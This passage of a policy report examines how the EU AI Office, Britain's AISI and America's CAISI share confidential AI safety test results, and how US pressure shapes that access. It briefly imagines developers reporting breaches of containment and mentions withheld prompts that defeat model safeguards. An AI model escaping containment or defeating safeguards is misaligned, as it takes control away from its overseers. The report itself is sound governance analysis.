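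The article has two exceptions that matter for diplomacy. It doesn't prevent the Commission from issuing warnings, including through cross-border cooperation. It also lets the Commission exchange confidential information, where necessary, with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements.

That wording creates a problem with Britain and the United States. AISI and CAISI have no regulatory powers, so they may not count as regulatory authorities. The Commission could perhaps sign an arrangement with a British regulator or with the government department that oversees AISI. But on a strict reading, it could share secrets more easily with a foreign market regulator that has never tested a model than with the people best able to understand those secrets.

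The office can also describe its findings in general terms, but with only a handful of companies, it is hard to do this without revealing which ones are involved. Suppose it told a summit that three developers had each reported a breach of containment in the past six months. If two of them had already disclosed theirs publicly, rivals and journalists would quickly start guessing the third.

#### AISI

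AISI's agreements with developers are mostly secret, but the terms seem to vary from case to case, since AISI names some models in its reports and withholds the names of others.

Such terms are more flexible than a law. A developer that wants another government to know about a danger can agree to share the information the same day. It can also refuse, and the other government may never learn that there was anything to ask about. Tests of open models avoid this problem.

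#### CAISI

Classified testing puts CAISI in the most difficult position, because results that draw on secret intelligence may be secret too. Britain and the United States both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so American officials can probably share classified findings with British officials fairly easily. The EU has had an agreement with the United States on protecting classified information since 2007, which makes sharing possible, but EU institutions have no comparable habit of sharing.

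Neither recipient could repeat the finding in an open meeting. Similarly, American diplomats could tell Beijing that a Chinese model had a dangerous ability, but they couldn't show how they knew without revealing the intelligence behind the test. The Kimi K3 assessment is more useful in such talks because Chinese officials can read and dispute it.

#### A partial solution

Canada's institute has proposed a general rule, which it calls "selective disclosure", in its paper for the network. Evaluators would openly state what a test was for and how they ran it, but withhold details that could help someone cause harm, such as test questions about biological weapons or the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Withholding the questions also stops them from leaking into training data and spoiling the next test.

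This would suit all three bodies, although other governments would have to accept a result that they can't fully repeat. They will accept it more readily from a tester with a good record. A new or distrusted body would have to show more of its evidence to be believed, but it may not be able to share that evidence.

### Relying on American technology

AISI's access depends on companies that answer to another government, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has warned against assuming that this access is permanent. Butcher lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could see again after the White House hold. DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so it isn't necessarily within Britain's control.

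Britain depends on these models for more than testing. Stan reports that in October Narayan set up a task force to defend government systems and said two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in them. If that work expands with American models, losing access would deprive Britain of part of its defences as well as its early test results.

This may limit what Britain is willing to say. Burnham wants common safety standards, while Trump prefers self-policing under September's voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. If Britain pushes hard for binding rules at the G20, it risks annoying the people who can put its testers at the back of the queue again. The government didn't criticise Anthropic in September when AISI missed Mythos 5.1. That is consistent with this worry, but the government may have thought quiet lobbying would work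 better.

The United States has openly pressured the EU. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the bloc's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. These disputes were mainly about platforms and digital taxes, but the European Commission also enforces the AI Act, which covers some of the same companies.

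Pressure of this kind affects the legal route differently. The White House could interrupt AISI's access by asking two companies to wait, but to stop the AI Office from sending questions, it has to persuade the Commission not to use a legal power. That power stays in the law, so a later Commission could still use it. American companies that sell models in Europe also remain bound by the Act during the dispute.

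The EU's knowledge is nearly as exposed as Britain's where it requires access to a new American model, because an American export order could prevent the Commission from getting the model, as the events of June showed. Its knowledge is most secure where it comes from companies' filings and replies. Washington would find it harder to stop a company from answering questions about products already on sale in Europe, although classification could remove some of the answers.

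The Commission's conduct so far is mixed evidence on whether the pressure has worked. It sent its first requests, some of them to American companies, within about three weeks of gaining its enforcement powers, but by early December it had not publicly gone further than asking questions. A small office with new powers and many replies to read might have moved at that speed without any pressure. The formal proceedings it is reportedly preparing against OpenAI and Anthropic would be a much clearer test, because both companies are American, so Washington would have an obvious reason to object.
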